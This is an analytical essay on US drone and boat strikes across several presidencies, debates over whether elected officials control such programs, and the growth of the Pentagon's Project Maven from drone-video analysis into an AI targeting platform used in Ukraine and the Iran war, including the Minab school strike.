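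If he was right, closing the CIA's detention program helped the drone program grow. The evidence is circumstantial. Drone strikes increased as detention declined, but Goldsmith's article does not identify anyone whom officials killed because they had nowhere to hold them, and other factors also favored strikes, such as the availability of more aircraft. Still, having nowhere to hold people does give officials an incentive to kill them. Anyone who counts 2009 as a victory for elected control should probably also consider what happened to the people the CIA would previously have detained.

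### The withdrawal from Afghanistan

Obama's 2009 review of the Afghan war, in which none of eighteen advisers spoke up for leaving, is among Glennon's better evidence. But Joe Biden withdrew in August 2021, carrying out an agreement Trump had made with the Taliban in February 2020. Biden overrode senior commanders to do it. Generals Mark Milley and Kenneth McKenzie told the Senate that September that they had favored keeping about 2,500 troops in Afghanistan. Biden also suffered politically when the Afghan government collapsed on live television.

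The American withdrawal from Afghanistan ended the war with the Taliban. This narrowed targeted killing, because membership in the Taliban no longer made someone a target. According to Just Security, the remaining strikes were limited to al-Qaeda, the Islamic State and groups that the US government considers associated with them, such as al-Shabaab in Somalia.

But Biden kept the power to strike. A drone killed al-Qaeda's leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, in Kabul in 2022, when no American troops were based in the country. The 2001 authorization stayed in force, along with a classified list of the groups it covers, and the administration showed no interest in a fight in Congress to replace it. Strikes fell overall under Biden, but he expanded operations in Somalia. Just Security argued that the policy would not last, and that a single attack under a later president might bring the whole war back.

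Biden's withdrawal from Afghanistan was a far bigger change than Obama's 2009 ban on CIA torture, but it has less legal protection. The ban survived Trump largely because Congress had made it law, and Congress passed no such law about Afghanistan or drone strikes. A future president who wanted to send troops back would face political and military obstacles but could still cite the 2001 authorization.

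The closure of the CIA's prisons and the withdrawal from Afghanistan show that presidents can overrule the security agencies on matters the agencies care about. They are weaker evidence about whether a president could remove AI targeting software on which all the other programs have come to rely. The prisons were a handful of buildings and Afghanistan was one country, while every branch of the military uses the Maven Smart System.

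### How much is consent to a secret program worth?

Critics dispute the claim that the country agreed to these programs, arguing that people can't agree to what they don't know about. Rachel Stohl and Shannon Dick of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, wrote in Defense One's *Redraw the Limits on Lethal Force Against Terror Groups* that because the policy was secret, outsiders could hardly judge whether the strikes worked or followed the government's own rules. They cited Trump's strike rules, which the Biden administration had just released in redacted form, nearly four years after Trump adopted them. Trump had run for reelection by then, and voters had had to rely on press reports of what the rules allowed.

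Goldsmith's account of pushback fits the interrogation program best, but even there it has a similar problem. The CIA long maintained that it had waterboarded only three prisoners. In November 2026, newly declassified FBI records described an apparent waterboarding at a secret prison in Afghanistan, which casts doubt on that number, according to IBTimes UK's *CIA May Have Waterboarded More Detainees Than Previously Admitted* (2026). If the CIA's count was wrong, Congress and the courts were reshaping a program they did not fully understand. Orpett (2026), in *9/11's Legacy of Torture*, argues that the United States still has not grappled with the torture or the law that enabled it.

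Other scholars raised related objections when Goldsmith's book came out. *An Insufficiently Accountable Presidency*, a symposium paper, criticized his theory of accountability as thin because it allowed high officials to order torture without consequences. A review that shares the book's title, *Power and Constraint*, suggested that many law professors and political scientists had gone easy on Obama because they sympathized with him. Goldsmith's system needs critics who keep pressing whoever is president. If they relax when their own side wins, a program can pass from one party to the other and gain approval from both without close scrutiny.

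Goldsmith can fairly answer that much about the program did become public. By 2012 anybody who read a newspaper knew that Obama was killing people with drones, and he won a second term. Voters had accepted the practice, at least as loosely as they accept most of what a president does. But they had not accepted any particular rule about who could be targeted, because they had not seen the rules, and they had no reliable count of the dead. Their consent to the program's existence was therefore fairly strong, but they had consented very little to its details, which raise most of the moral questions about targeted killing.

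Delay makes this worse for software. Leaks, lawsuits and inspectors took several years to change the interrogation program, but that was soon enough to matter because the methods stayed recognizable throughout. A targeting model may go through many versions in that time, so reporters could learn how one version behaved only after the military has stopped using it.

### What each view predicts

The views differ most on what happens when somebody tries to change a program. The predictions below are for the typical case, since a few exceptions wouldn't disprove any of the views. How presidents treat limits on force may be the most revealing evidence, because a president who inherits both a permission and a restriction can keep one and drop the other.

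| Question | Programs escape elected control | Governments agree to keep them | Leaders can and do end them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did use grow regardless of party? | Yes, even under presidents who promised less | Use follows threats and results, so it can grow or shrink under either party | No; it changes noticeably when a president wants it to |
| Do limits last? | Limits wear away while permissions stay | Limits last if Congress, courts and later presidents accept them | Limits last if leaders get them into law; the next president can drop the rest |
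| Do legal opinions bind? | Yes; they pile up and successors rarely withdraw them | Successors keep those they find sound and drop those that public criticism has discredited | No; a president can set them aside at once, as Obama did in 2009 |
| Does secrecy block review? | Yes; outsiders learn too little, too late | It delays review, but leaks, lawsuits and inspectors bring out enough | It does not stop a president from ending a program, but the public may be unable to confirm the end |
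| Can suppliers and Congress force change? | Rarely; agencies replace suppliers, and legislators fear blame | Yes, but they seldom try because most of them agree with the program | Congress can, with a statute or by refusing money; a supplier can only if the government has no substitute |

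## Campaign promises and drone strikes from Bush to Trump's second term

Outside the main war zones, strikes grew about tenfold from George W. Bush to Barack Obama and rose somewhat further in Donald Trump's first term. They fell steeply under Joe Biden, then reached a record high in Somalia after Trump returned to office. If targeted killing had escaped elected control, strikes should have kept growing whoever won, including under presidents who promised fewer. The long-term trend is upward, but with large reversals, and some of the growth broke campaign promises less clearly than it appears to.

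### What the candidates said

The strike totals below come from New America, a Washington think tank that tracks these campaigns. Viable Opposition's blog post *Death from the Skies* (2021) reproduced New America's figures for Pakistan and Yemen up to July 2021, and Turse's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia* (2026) gave its figures for Somalia under each president. The total for Trump's second term adds the 126 operations of 2025 listed in New America's *A Guide to Trump's Second-Term Military Strikes and Actions* (2026) to the 112 strikes of 2026, up to December 3, reported in DeCamp's *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026).

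| President | What he said | Strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush | October 11, 2000: "I don't think our troops ought to be used for what's called nation-building" | 60 | 7.5 |
| Obama | August 1, 2007, on terrorist leaders in Pakistan: if its president "won't act, we will" | 586 | 73 |
| Trump, first term | December 2, 2015, on terrorists: "you have to take out their families" | 338 | 85 |
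| Biden | Early 2020: "It is past time to end the forever wars" | 51, Somalia only | 13 |
| Trump, second term | November 6, 2024, on winning: "I'm going to stop wars" | About 238, Somalia only | About 127 |

Biden's total leaves out Yemen, where he ordered no strikes in his first six months. The last two rows also leave out the war against the Houthis, the movement that controls much of Yemen. Biden began bombing them in January 2024, and Trump did so on a larger scale in the spring of 2025.

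Bush's campaign remarks were about peacekeeping and came a year before the September 11 attacks, so they are almost no guide to his position on drones. As a candidate, Obama said plainly that he would attack terrorists inside Pakistan without its permission, and he did, though he had opposed the invasion of Iraq and many people remember him as the antiwar candidate of 2008. In 2015, Trump promised more violence against terrorists, and his first term was consistent with that.

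Biden qualified his promise in the same *Foreign Affairs* article, saying he would keep fighting al-Qaeda and the Islamic State. As president, he ordered strikes less often but did not stop them. The gap between campaign statements and strikes is widest in Trump's second term, although he had also said in a 2023 campaign video that it was time to "wage war on the cartels". His statements about stopping wars gave voters little reason to expect a record bombing campaign in Somalia.

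When candidates promise to end wars, they mostly mean bringing soldiers home, and drones are a way to keep fighting without them. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Obama’s covert drone war in numbers* (2017) made this point about Obama, who wanted to get out of ground wars while still fighting al-Qaeda. As vice president, Biden favored an aggressive drone campaign in Afghanistan over a large increase in troops, according to The Intercept's *Biden’s War Policy Offers Chance for Change*. Keeping a promise to withdraw troops can therefore lead to more strikes, and voters who wanted less killing may not realize that they voted for drone strikes instead.

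### Rises and falls

The totals hide large movements within countries. These figures are New America's unless the table gives another source.

| Country and president | Strikes | Per year | People killed | Civilians among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, Bush | 48 | 6 | 399–540 | 116–137 |
| Pakistan, Obama | 353 | 44 | 1,934–3,094 | 129–162 |
| Pakistan, Trump's first term | 13 | 3 | 33–68 | 0–4 |
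| Yemen, Bush | 1 | 0.1 | 6 | None confirmed |
| Yemen, Obama | 185 | 23 | 1,094–1,394 | 88–101 |
| Yemen, Trump's first term | 106 | 27 | 278–375 | 27–48 |
| Somalia, Bush | 11 | 1 | Up to 144 | Up to 55 |
| Somalia, Obama | 48 | 6 | Up to 553 | 3–12 (Bureau) |
| Somalia, Trump's first term | 219 | 55 | No total | 6–31 |
| Somalia, Biden | 51 | 13 | 120 in 2023 (US count) | None in 2023 (US count) |
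| Somalia, Trump's second term | About 238 | About 127 | Nearly 200 militants in 2025 | No total |

American drone strikes in Pakistan began to increase under Bush, in the second half of 2008. They peaked at 122 in 2010, while Obama was sending more troops to neighboring Afghanistan, and then fell to 13 in 2015 and 2016 combined, according to New America's *The Drones in Pakistan Are Silent* (2018). Trump resumed strikes in March 2017 after a nine-month pause but kept them at a similarly low rate. New America's *Quietly, Pakistan Wages a Deadly Drone Campaign Inside Its Own Borders* (2025) reported no American strike there since mid-2018.

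No president announced the end of the drone campaign in Pakistan. DePetris attributes its end to the winding down of the Afghan war. The Bureau suggested in 2017 that the United States might have run out of targets after the Pakistani army's 18-month offensive in the tribal areas. Almost all of the campaign's growth and decline took place under Obama, who never renounced it. It ended under Trump, who had loosened the rules on strikes.

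US strikes in Yemen rose and fell in a similar way. Obama's first strike there, in December 2009, was meant for al-Qaeda but hit a tribe with cluster munitions and killed 55 people, 21 of them children. The campaign grew from 2011, when American aircraft helped Yemeni forces retake territory in the south. In March 2017 the US military under Trump carried out between 25 and 40 attacks in five days. By DePetris's figures, strikes then dropped from 41 in 2018 to four in 2020, again without a change of president.

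The number of strikes in Somalia has followed changes of president much more closely. The Bureau counted 14 strikes in 2016, Obama's last full year. Trump then gave commanders more freedom to attack, and strikes reached a record 63 in 2019. Biden moved approval back to the White House and ordered no strikes there in his first weeks in office. In 2023 the United States carried out 18 strikes and one ground raid. Biden's average was well below Trump's but still about twice Obama's.

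In 2025 Trump's defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, dropped the White House approval requirement. A spokeswoman for the US military's Africa Command confirmed that strikes in Somalia had increased as a result, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Quietly Oversees Record-Breaking 58 Bombing Strikes In Somalia*. Long War Journal (2026) counted 132 strikes in 2025, of which at least 77 hit the Islamic State's Somali branch while forces from Puntland, a region in the northeast, were driving it out of the mountains. That offensive later died down, but the 112 strikes in 2026 through December 3 work out to about 121 a year, very close to the 2025 total, so the change in approval probably contributed to the increase too.

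Strikes in the declared war zones were far more numerous and declined more. According to Reason, Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm, recorded more than 16,000 air and artillery strikes in Iraq and Syria during Trump's first term and 39 in Biden's first year. Biden deserves only some of the credit, because the Islamic State had lost the last of its territory there in March 2019, nearly two years before he took office.

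### Signature strikes and the move from the CIA to the military

As the campaigns grew, their targets extended well beyond the terrorist leaders Obama had talked about in 2007. By New America's figures, leaders made up only 3.1 percent of the people killed in Pakistan. One reason is signature strikes, which select targets by their behavior and which Obama used more than Bush had.

The largest single strike the Bureau had recorded hit an al-Shabaab training camp in Somalia in March 2016 and killed 150 people. The military can hardly have identified all 150 individually, though the Bureau does not call it a signature strike. Judging people by what they seem to be doing also leads to errors. In December 2013 drones killed at least 12 people in a convoy in Yemen that Human Rights Watch later found to be a wedding party. In September 2016 the United States bombed people it mistook for al-Shabaab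 fighters and killed ten members of a militia that was reportedly a US ally.

The CIA carried out every strike in Pakistan until May 2016, when the military killed the leader of the Afghan Taliban there. Pakistan accounted for 60 percent of Obama's strikes in the three countries but 4 percent of those in Trump's first term. So the CIA's share of strikes probably fell a good deal just because its main campaign shrank, whatever any president decided about who should run the program.

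For a while this made strikes easier for the public to follow, because Africa Command announces most of its attacks and the CIA does not. New America's *How Many People Does the U.S. Assess it Killed in Somalia* lists every strike the United States acknowledged there in 2023 and the U.S. estimate of how many people each killed, based on press releases and replies to New America's questions. In 2025 the command stopped giving casualty estimates, so a similar list is no longer possible. DeCamp's *US Announces Its 91st Airstrike of the Year in Somalia* (2026) cites a Guardian investigation that found that strikes on the town of Jamaame in November 2025 killed 12 civilians, eight of them children.

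### Why the counts differ

New America counted 353 strikes in Pakistan during Obama's eight years in office, and the Bureau counted 373. Their estimates of civilian deaths differ more widely, at 129 to 162 for New America and 257 to 634 for the Bureau. The government gave lower figures than either. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Questioning Obama’s Drone Deaths Data*, it said that 473 strikes from 2009 to 2015 had killed between 64 and 116 civilians in all the places it counted. The Bureau's range for the same period was 380 to 801.

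Drone strikes are hard to count partly because it is unclear which places to include. The official total left out declared war zones, and most trackers count those separately. In 2016 the Bureau recorded 55 strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia and 1,071 in Afghanistan. Governments can also change which places fall under war-zone rules. In 2017 Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", which brought in war-zone targeting rules without a declaration of war, as Small Wars Journal's *Somalia’s Endless War* (2026) explains. A tally that excluded such areas could show strikes falling while they were rising.

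Tallies of targeted killings in Yemen leave out the largest recent killing of civilians there, Trump's 2025 campaign against the Houthis. Airwars tracked reports that the campaign killed at least 224 civilians that spring. New America counts 115 to 149 civilians killed in all American counterterrorism strikes in Yemen from 2002 to mid-2021.

Secrecy also makes it hard to agree on what happened. A Columbia Law School study of the counts noted that trackers rely mostly on news reports because the government withholds its own data. When the Obama administration published figures, it did not break them down by date or place, so nobody could match them to particular strikes. Trackers also set different standards of proof. Airwars confirmed, or had high confidence in, 196 American actions in Yemen between January 2017 and October 2020. New America lists 106 strikes for Trump's first term and mentions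 another 82 for which it had too little detail. The combined total of 188 is close to Airwars' count, so the two groups disagree mainly about how much detail a strike needs before it is counted.

The United Arab Emirates has been striking the same militants with drones in northeastern Somalia, and The Guardian reported in November 2026 that the United States was coordinating with Emirati forces. Witnesses may be unable to tell which country carried out a strike.

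Trackers disagree most about who was a civilian. The political science blog Duck of Minerva examined how Bergen and Tiedemann's dataset recorded a strike on December 31, 2009. One news agency reported two dead and could not say whether they were militants. Another reported three dead militants whose identities were unknown. The dataset recorded two to five al-Qaeda or Taliban deaths. Other trackers would have classified the dead as unknown, and according to Lawfare, such choices account for much of the difference between the totals.

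Counts based on news reports are probably too low where few reporters go. Mwatana, a Yemeni human rights group, examined 12 American attacks from the first two years of Trump's presidency and found that they killed at least 38 civilians. New America's estimate for all four years is 27 to 48. When Airwars took over the Somalia data from the Bureau, it added ground operations and newly released documents, and the estimate of civilians killed since 2007 rose from 10–58 to 71–139. The upper estimate has since risen to 170, while the US military admits to six.

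The numbers are therefore much better evidence of how often presidents ordered strikes than of whom the strikes killed. The Bureau counted 57 strikes under Bush and 563 under Obama, almost the same tenfold rise that New America found. Comparisons of civilian deaths between presidents are less reliable, except where the change is very large. New America's figures for Pakistan imply more than two civilian deaths per strike under Bush and fewer than 0.5 under Obama. The Bureau also found that civilian deaths per strike fell during Obama's first term, so the decline is probably real.

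### The boat strikes

On July 25, 2025, Trump directed the Pentagon to use force against "foreign criminal groups" the government had designated as terrorist organizations. On August 5, Hegseth ordered lethal strikes on boats suspected of carrying drugs. According to *Opinion & Order* (Engelmayer, 2026), a ruling in a lawsuit over the secret legal opinion on the strikes, the order reportedly did not require the military to identify anyone on board. The first attack came on September 2 in the Caribbean, and the campaign later spread to the eastern Pacific.

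Trump announced that the first strike had hit "positively identified" members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang (quoted in ABC News, *US could be forced to release legal justification for boat strikes*, 2026). The military may have identified the people on the first boat even if the order did not require it, but the administration has published little evidence about any of the boats.

By May 2026 the military had carried out around 60 attacks and killed close to 200 people. After a lull of more than a month, a strike on November 30 killed six. It was the 73rd strike the military had disclosed, and it raised the death toll to at least 246 by the Associated Press's count and at least 249 by the news agency UPI's, according to Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026). A strike on December 5 killed two more, bringing the toll to at least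 248 by the count in CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026). The military has averaged about 59 strikes a year, more than Obama's average in Pakistan.

The targets are new, but the method is much more familiar. Earlier presidents said they were killing members of al-Qaeda and groups they linked to it, whereas drug smuggling is a crime for which the authorities normally arrest people. Southern Command, which runs American operations in the region, justified the November 30 strike by saying that a "go-fast vessel" was on a known smuggling route and that intelligence had confirmed its involvement. Apart from the intelligence, which outsiders cannot check, this is essentially the kind of signature used to choose targets in earlier drone strikes.

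The dispute over who counts as a civilian is also at its most extreme in this campaign. Southern Command calls the dead "narco-terrorists", while Turse counts them all as civilians, on the view that suspected criminals who pose no imminent threat are not lawful military targets. The two sides agree almost exactly on how many people died, but their counts of civilian deaths differ by more than 200.

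### Which explanation fits

The record is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the view that elected officials do not control these programs. If managers decided the number of strikes, the number in Somalia should not have changed so much after each of the last three changes of president. It rose under Trump, fell under Biden and rose again under Trump, and each time the president or his defense secretary had changed who could approve a strike. Party does not explain the pattern either, since the tenfold increase came under Obama and the sharpest fall under Biden, both Democrats.

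Somalia offers some support for Glennon's idea that security programs are easier to grow than to shrink. Biden wanted fewer strikes, but his yearly rate there was double Obama's and nine times Bush's. A reduction that stops well above the old level is roughly what Glennon would predict. Pakistan is the counterexample, because strikes there fell to zero and have stayed at zero for eight years, although the CIA had spent a decade building the campaign.

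Pakistan and Yemen fit better with the view that governments choose continuity, at least in the version where strikes depend on threats and results. Strikes rose and fell with the fighting on the ground, often in the middle of a presidency. But that view also requires some evidence that the American public agreed, and there is very little in the campaign statements. Obama told voters about Pakistan, but Somalia, where strikes have grown most since, hardly came up in any of these elections.

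The boat strikes don't fit either explanation well. The managers Glennon describes protect existing programs and avoid new risks, but this campaign started with an order from the president. In Goldsmith's account, Congress and the courts reshape a program before the next president adopts it, but the Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion on the boat strikes three days after the first attack.

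The ACLU's concern about precedent is better supported, since it took only one directive to apply an established practice to a new kind of suspect. The precedent made the boat campaign easier to start, but starting it was Trump's decision, since Obama and Biden had the same precedent and neither used it against smugglers.

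## Project Maven's growth from video analysis to targeting platform

American strikes in Somalia rose and fell with changes of president, but the AI software that the military first tried there has grown through three administrations. No president is publicly known to have tried to stop it. Its purpose has also changed, from helping analysts watch video to helping commanders choose targets and weapons.

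Much of the program's public history comes from the journalist Katrina Manson's *Project Maven* (2026), a book based on more than 200 interviews. Kraus praised the book's neutral tone but thought readers might wonder whether some officials had given Manson a curated view.

### Watching drone video

The project was largely the idea of Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel. In Afghanistan, a few months after September 11, Cukor listed al-Qaeda targets in Excel and drew the connections between them in PowerPoint, but this did not help much. In 2011 he helped bring Palantir's data software to the war. Its users combined records from different sources and found that American forces had raided the same location at least 20 times.

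Cukor later moved to the Pentagon, where he proposed having AI go through the drone video that analysts had no time to watch. Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, asked for a demonstration. One of Cukor's colleagues paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified footage. The model only put a white dot on the screen when a certain kind of object appeared, but the demonstration impressed Work.

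Work, an Obama appointee still in office three months into Trump's presidency, signed the project's founding memo on April 26, 2017. The Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017) gave the team the narrow first task of automating part of the analysis of drone video for the campaign against the Islamic State. The team would label data, build or buy algorithms, and fit them into existing military systems in 90-day sprints. If that worked, it would move on to other areas of defense intelligence. Work did not mention recommending targets or choosing weapons. He asked for monthly updates and set up a steering group that included Pentagon lawyers, so the project began under fairly close civilian supervision.

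According to a 2017 Department of Defense article, the Maven team first concentrated on 38 classes of objects. Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work wanted algorithms in the field by the end of that year, and the team met the deadline by deploying them in Somalia. The special operators there found the software useless and disconnected it. A contractor later helped them get some use out of it, mostly for spotting people and vehicles, but more than half of its detections were wrong.

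An early article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, by contrast, called the project's success "frankly incredible" and reported strong praise from intelligence users. The two accounts may concern different units, but the earlier one gave readers little idea of how the software performed in Somalia.

In 2018 the project reached more than 60 sites, at least eight of them in Afghanistan. By then its algorithms also handled text, photographs, and footage from security cameras and blimps. Google's departure was a setback, but the work continued.

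### From intelligence to targeting

At first, users saw Maven's detections in whatever program they already used to watch drone video. In 2018 Cukor started working with several organizations, including Palantir, on a dedicated platform. Palantir's prototype largely won out and became the Maven Smart System.

The 18th Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters that deploys at short notice, began testing in 2020 whether the platform could help with targeting. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the corps developed it through exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Each exercise began with simple simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets. Companies revised the software in 90-day cycles between exercises, and some sent engineers to work beside the soldiers. Many soldiers doubted at first that AI would help the artillery. They later became more selective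 about when to trust it, and switched off algorithms when they noticed the accuracy dropping.

Probasco credits this change of direction mostly to Cukor, to Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who ran AI for the corps's artillery, and to General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps. They had the backing of Work's original memo and of senior civilians. But intelligence officials had expected to spend the money on analysis, and some resented seeing it go to the artillery.

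Maven had started as a way to watch more video, and it was now helping to decide what to shoot at. This is arguably the most important step in the project's history for democratic review. Nothing in Probasco's account suggests that a president or Congress considered it a separate decision. It probably attracted so little attention because the officers could reasonably see it as the next improvement to a tool they already had.

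The corps went to Europe within 48 hours of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. By May, after some technical trouble, it was frequently sending the Ukrainians what it called "points of interest", a name the Americans chose to avoid implying that they were fighting Russia. Each point typically included a potential target's elevation, a time stamp and a slightly imprecise location. Ukraine could hit these targets more easily once it received HIMARS launchers, which can fire GPS-guided missiles. Ukraine decided whether to strike, so the 267 points sent on the busiest day are not a count of targets hit.

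The Biden administration divided the program in 2022. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite and aerial imagery, took over the computer-vision models. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the Maven Smart System's licenses and managed its text functions. The NGA's new director that year was the skeptic who later came to support Maven, and the program kept spreading through the military even before that change of mind.

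### How a target moves through the system

Users of the Maven Smart System start with a map that combines many data feeds. At Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, it combined 179 feeds in 2024, according to Manson's reporting as cited by CSIS. Cukor has said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time assembling such data and 3 percent analyzing it.

After a computer-vision model labels an object, a person confirms or rejects the label. The review can take a while if the analyst compares the label with other sources, or hardly any time. One officer described rapidly approving the algorithm's conclusions: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

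In a public demonstration in March 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, showed that a confirmed detection can become a proposed target in a few clicks. Staff narrow the list to lawful targets and rank them by priority before anyone matches weapons to them. After a strike, analysts record their damage assessment in the same system, so anyone who later looks at the site can see whether the strike worked.

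Language models are a more recent addition. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's Claude to classified networks. Claude then supplied the system's language functions, and the military reportedly used it that way in the Iran war. Users can ask questions in ordinary English and get answers drawn from reports on the system. In a 2023 Palantir demonstration, an analyst asked an assistant about battlefield conditions and received several proposed courses of action. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at the NGA, told Manson that language models can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections. Another use is working out which intelligence the rules allow the military to share with an ally.

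An unnamed NGA official told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. If the gains multiply, targeting is now 50 times faster than before Maven, but CSIS does not say how either figure was measured. Language models' mistakes are also harder to catch than computer vision's. An analyst can see at a glance that a box is around the wrong truck, but checking a summary of a thousand detections might take longer than writing it by hand.

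### The evidence on speed

In the best-known comparison, Probasco reports that about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. Military experts widely regard the Iraq cell as the most efficient in American history.

The comparison was not a controlled test. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise. The corps was working with practice targets, while the Iraq cell was fighting a war. Probasco's team does not say which measure of performance the two cells matched on. The figure of 20 also seems to leave out many people the cell relied on, including engineers from at least 21 companies. A large saving in staff is very plausible, but the ratio of 100 to 1 is best treated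 as rough.

In the Iran war, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. CSIS called this ten times what was possible before the system existed. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Stanley later said Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days.

| | Number | Period | One every |
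|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, busiest day | 267 possible targets passed on | 1 day | 5 minutes 24 seconds |
| Iran, first day | More than 1,000 targets struck | 1 day | 86 seconds |
| Iran, whole campaign to that point | 13,000 targets struck | 38 days | 4 minutes 13 seconds |
| Army leaders' goal, as of 2024 | 1,000 decisions to choose or dismiss a target | 1 hour | 3.6 seconds |

These intervals are averages and do not measure how long anyone thought about a target. Many people work at once, and planners had probably prepared much of the first day's list before the war began. That would help explain why the pace over the whole campaign was about a third of the first day's. The Army's goal is more worrying because if a cell of 20 people split 1,000 decisions an hour equally and did nothing else, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

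Accounts also differ on what the software contributed in Iran. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said it identified top-priority targets and helped choose weapons for them. But a former senior defense official quoted in DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) said people who watched Stanley's demonstration might wrongly conclude that AI was running the war.

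There is less public evidence on accuracy, and it is less favorable. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times cited after the war began, Maven correctly identified objects roughly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. The models have very likely improved since. In principle, analysts who check the labels should catch many of the errors, but an analyst who accepts nearly every label adds very little accuracy.

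### The school in Minab

At about 10:45 a.m. on February 28, 2026, the first day of the Iran war, a strike hit the Shajarah Tayyiba elementary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 dead, and a United Nations mission later put the number at 157. More than 100 of the dead were children, according to AP (2026), and the strike was the deadliest reported in the war.

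The United States was almost certainly responsible for the school strike in Iran. In March The New York Times reported that a military investigation had provisionally reached that conclusion. The strike relied on outdated targeting data, according to findings discussed in Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026). Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* pointed out that the school was on the site of a military base, but satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. An American analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier. Investigators found that others missed the analyst's note and that the military's systems did not share information properly, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarized in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

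AI's role in the strike is much less clear. Semafor's sources blamed people who had reviewed the target using old information. A chatbot such as Claude apparently was not decisive in choosing the target, according to heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*. But Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

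All three reports could be correct. Maven might have taken an old entry from a list of military sites, given it a high priority, and presented it to a reviewer who had no reason to doubt it. The mistake would then have begun with people who failed to update the list, and the software would have helped turn it into a strike. No public finding establishes this. Central Command declined to say in March whether AI had a role, and by late October the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry. David Petraeus, a retired general, said that month that he believed a human had made the final decision. That is likely, but it would be true of nearly any strike planned with Maven, so it reveals little about the software's role in this one.

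Knowing when someone last checked the target would help explain the failure. If a reviewer approved it in a hurry that morning, the speed of the campaign is partly to blame. If planners had approved it months earlier, they had plenty of time, and the failure could have happened without AI. The military usually reviews the intelligence behind a strike like this, but in July its leaders had still not ordered a review, according to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026).

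Central Command responded to the strike, the worst known failure of the campaign, by tightening its targeting procedures and using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Software that compares old notes with new targets might well have prevented the strike if the main problem was that nobody connected the two. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September doubted that human approval was a sufficient safeguard, because AI leaves people less time to intervene, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

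### Why "program of record" has two dates

Some sources say that Maven became a program of record in 2023 and others say 2026, because they are referring to different parts of it. The NGA's share of Project Maven, which included the computer-vision models and the cloud infrastructure, became a program of record called Maven when the agency took it over. A 2024 Palantir press release gives the date as 2023, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026).

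The targeting platform did not have the same status. In 2024 Probasco wrote that the version used in Scarlet Dragon had no guaranteed long-term funding, and that the Chief Digital and AI Office paid for some of its development. On March 9, 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the Maven Smart System itself become a program of record by the end of September. The 2023 designation of "Maven" as a program of record could easily be mistaken for formal approval of the targeting software, but it came almost three years before Feinberg's order.

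Feinberg gave officials nearly two dozen tasks in the four-page memo. The NGA would hand over administration of the platform to the Chief Digital and AI Office, and the Army would manage the contracts. The system would enter the Pentagon's five-year spending plan. He also asked for a study of whether it should eventually join a larger office in charge of linking the military's sensors and weapons. When DefenseScoop asked how this differed from the 2023 change, the NGA referred the question to the Pentagon, which declined to answer.

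Probasco told DefenseScoop that Maven was so successful because it had "very little structure", and she doubted it would have grown as fast if it had become a program of record earlier. That is a good argument for letting soldiers experiment, but it also means that formal approval came after the platform had spread. Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every combatant command, the major headquarters that run American operations, already had Maven when Feinberg signed.

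### Growth across three administrations

The Maven Smart System reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September 2026 that the number had grown from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000. By these figures, the number of users grew about fivefold in 16 months, doubling roughly every seven months.

The number of Maven users was growing slightly faster in percentage terms before the Iran war, although Mazol linked the recent growth to the war. From May to January, the number doubled about every six months, and after January doubling took eight months. The war may still have brought in people who would not otherwise have joined, since the system gained about 50,000 users after January, compared with 30,000 in the earlier period. These figures do not separate people who plan strikes every day from those who log in once a month.

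Many of the new users probably do not work on targeting. By September 2026 the system also supported logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026). Stanley said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems for analyzing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all of its commands, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

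| Change of president | What changed afterward | What carried on |
|---|---|---|
| Obama to Trump, 2017 | Work started the project | Work himself, for the first months, and the drone campaigns that produced the video |
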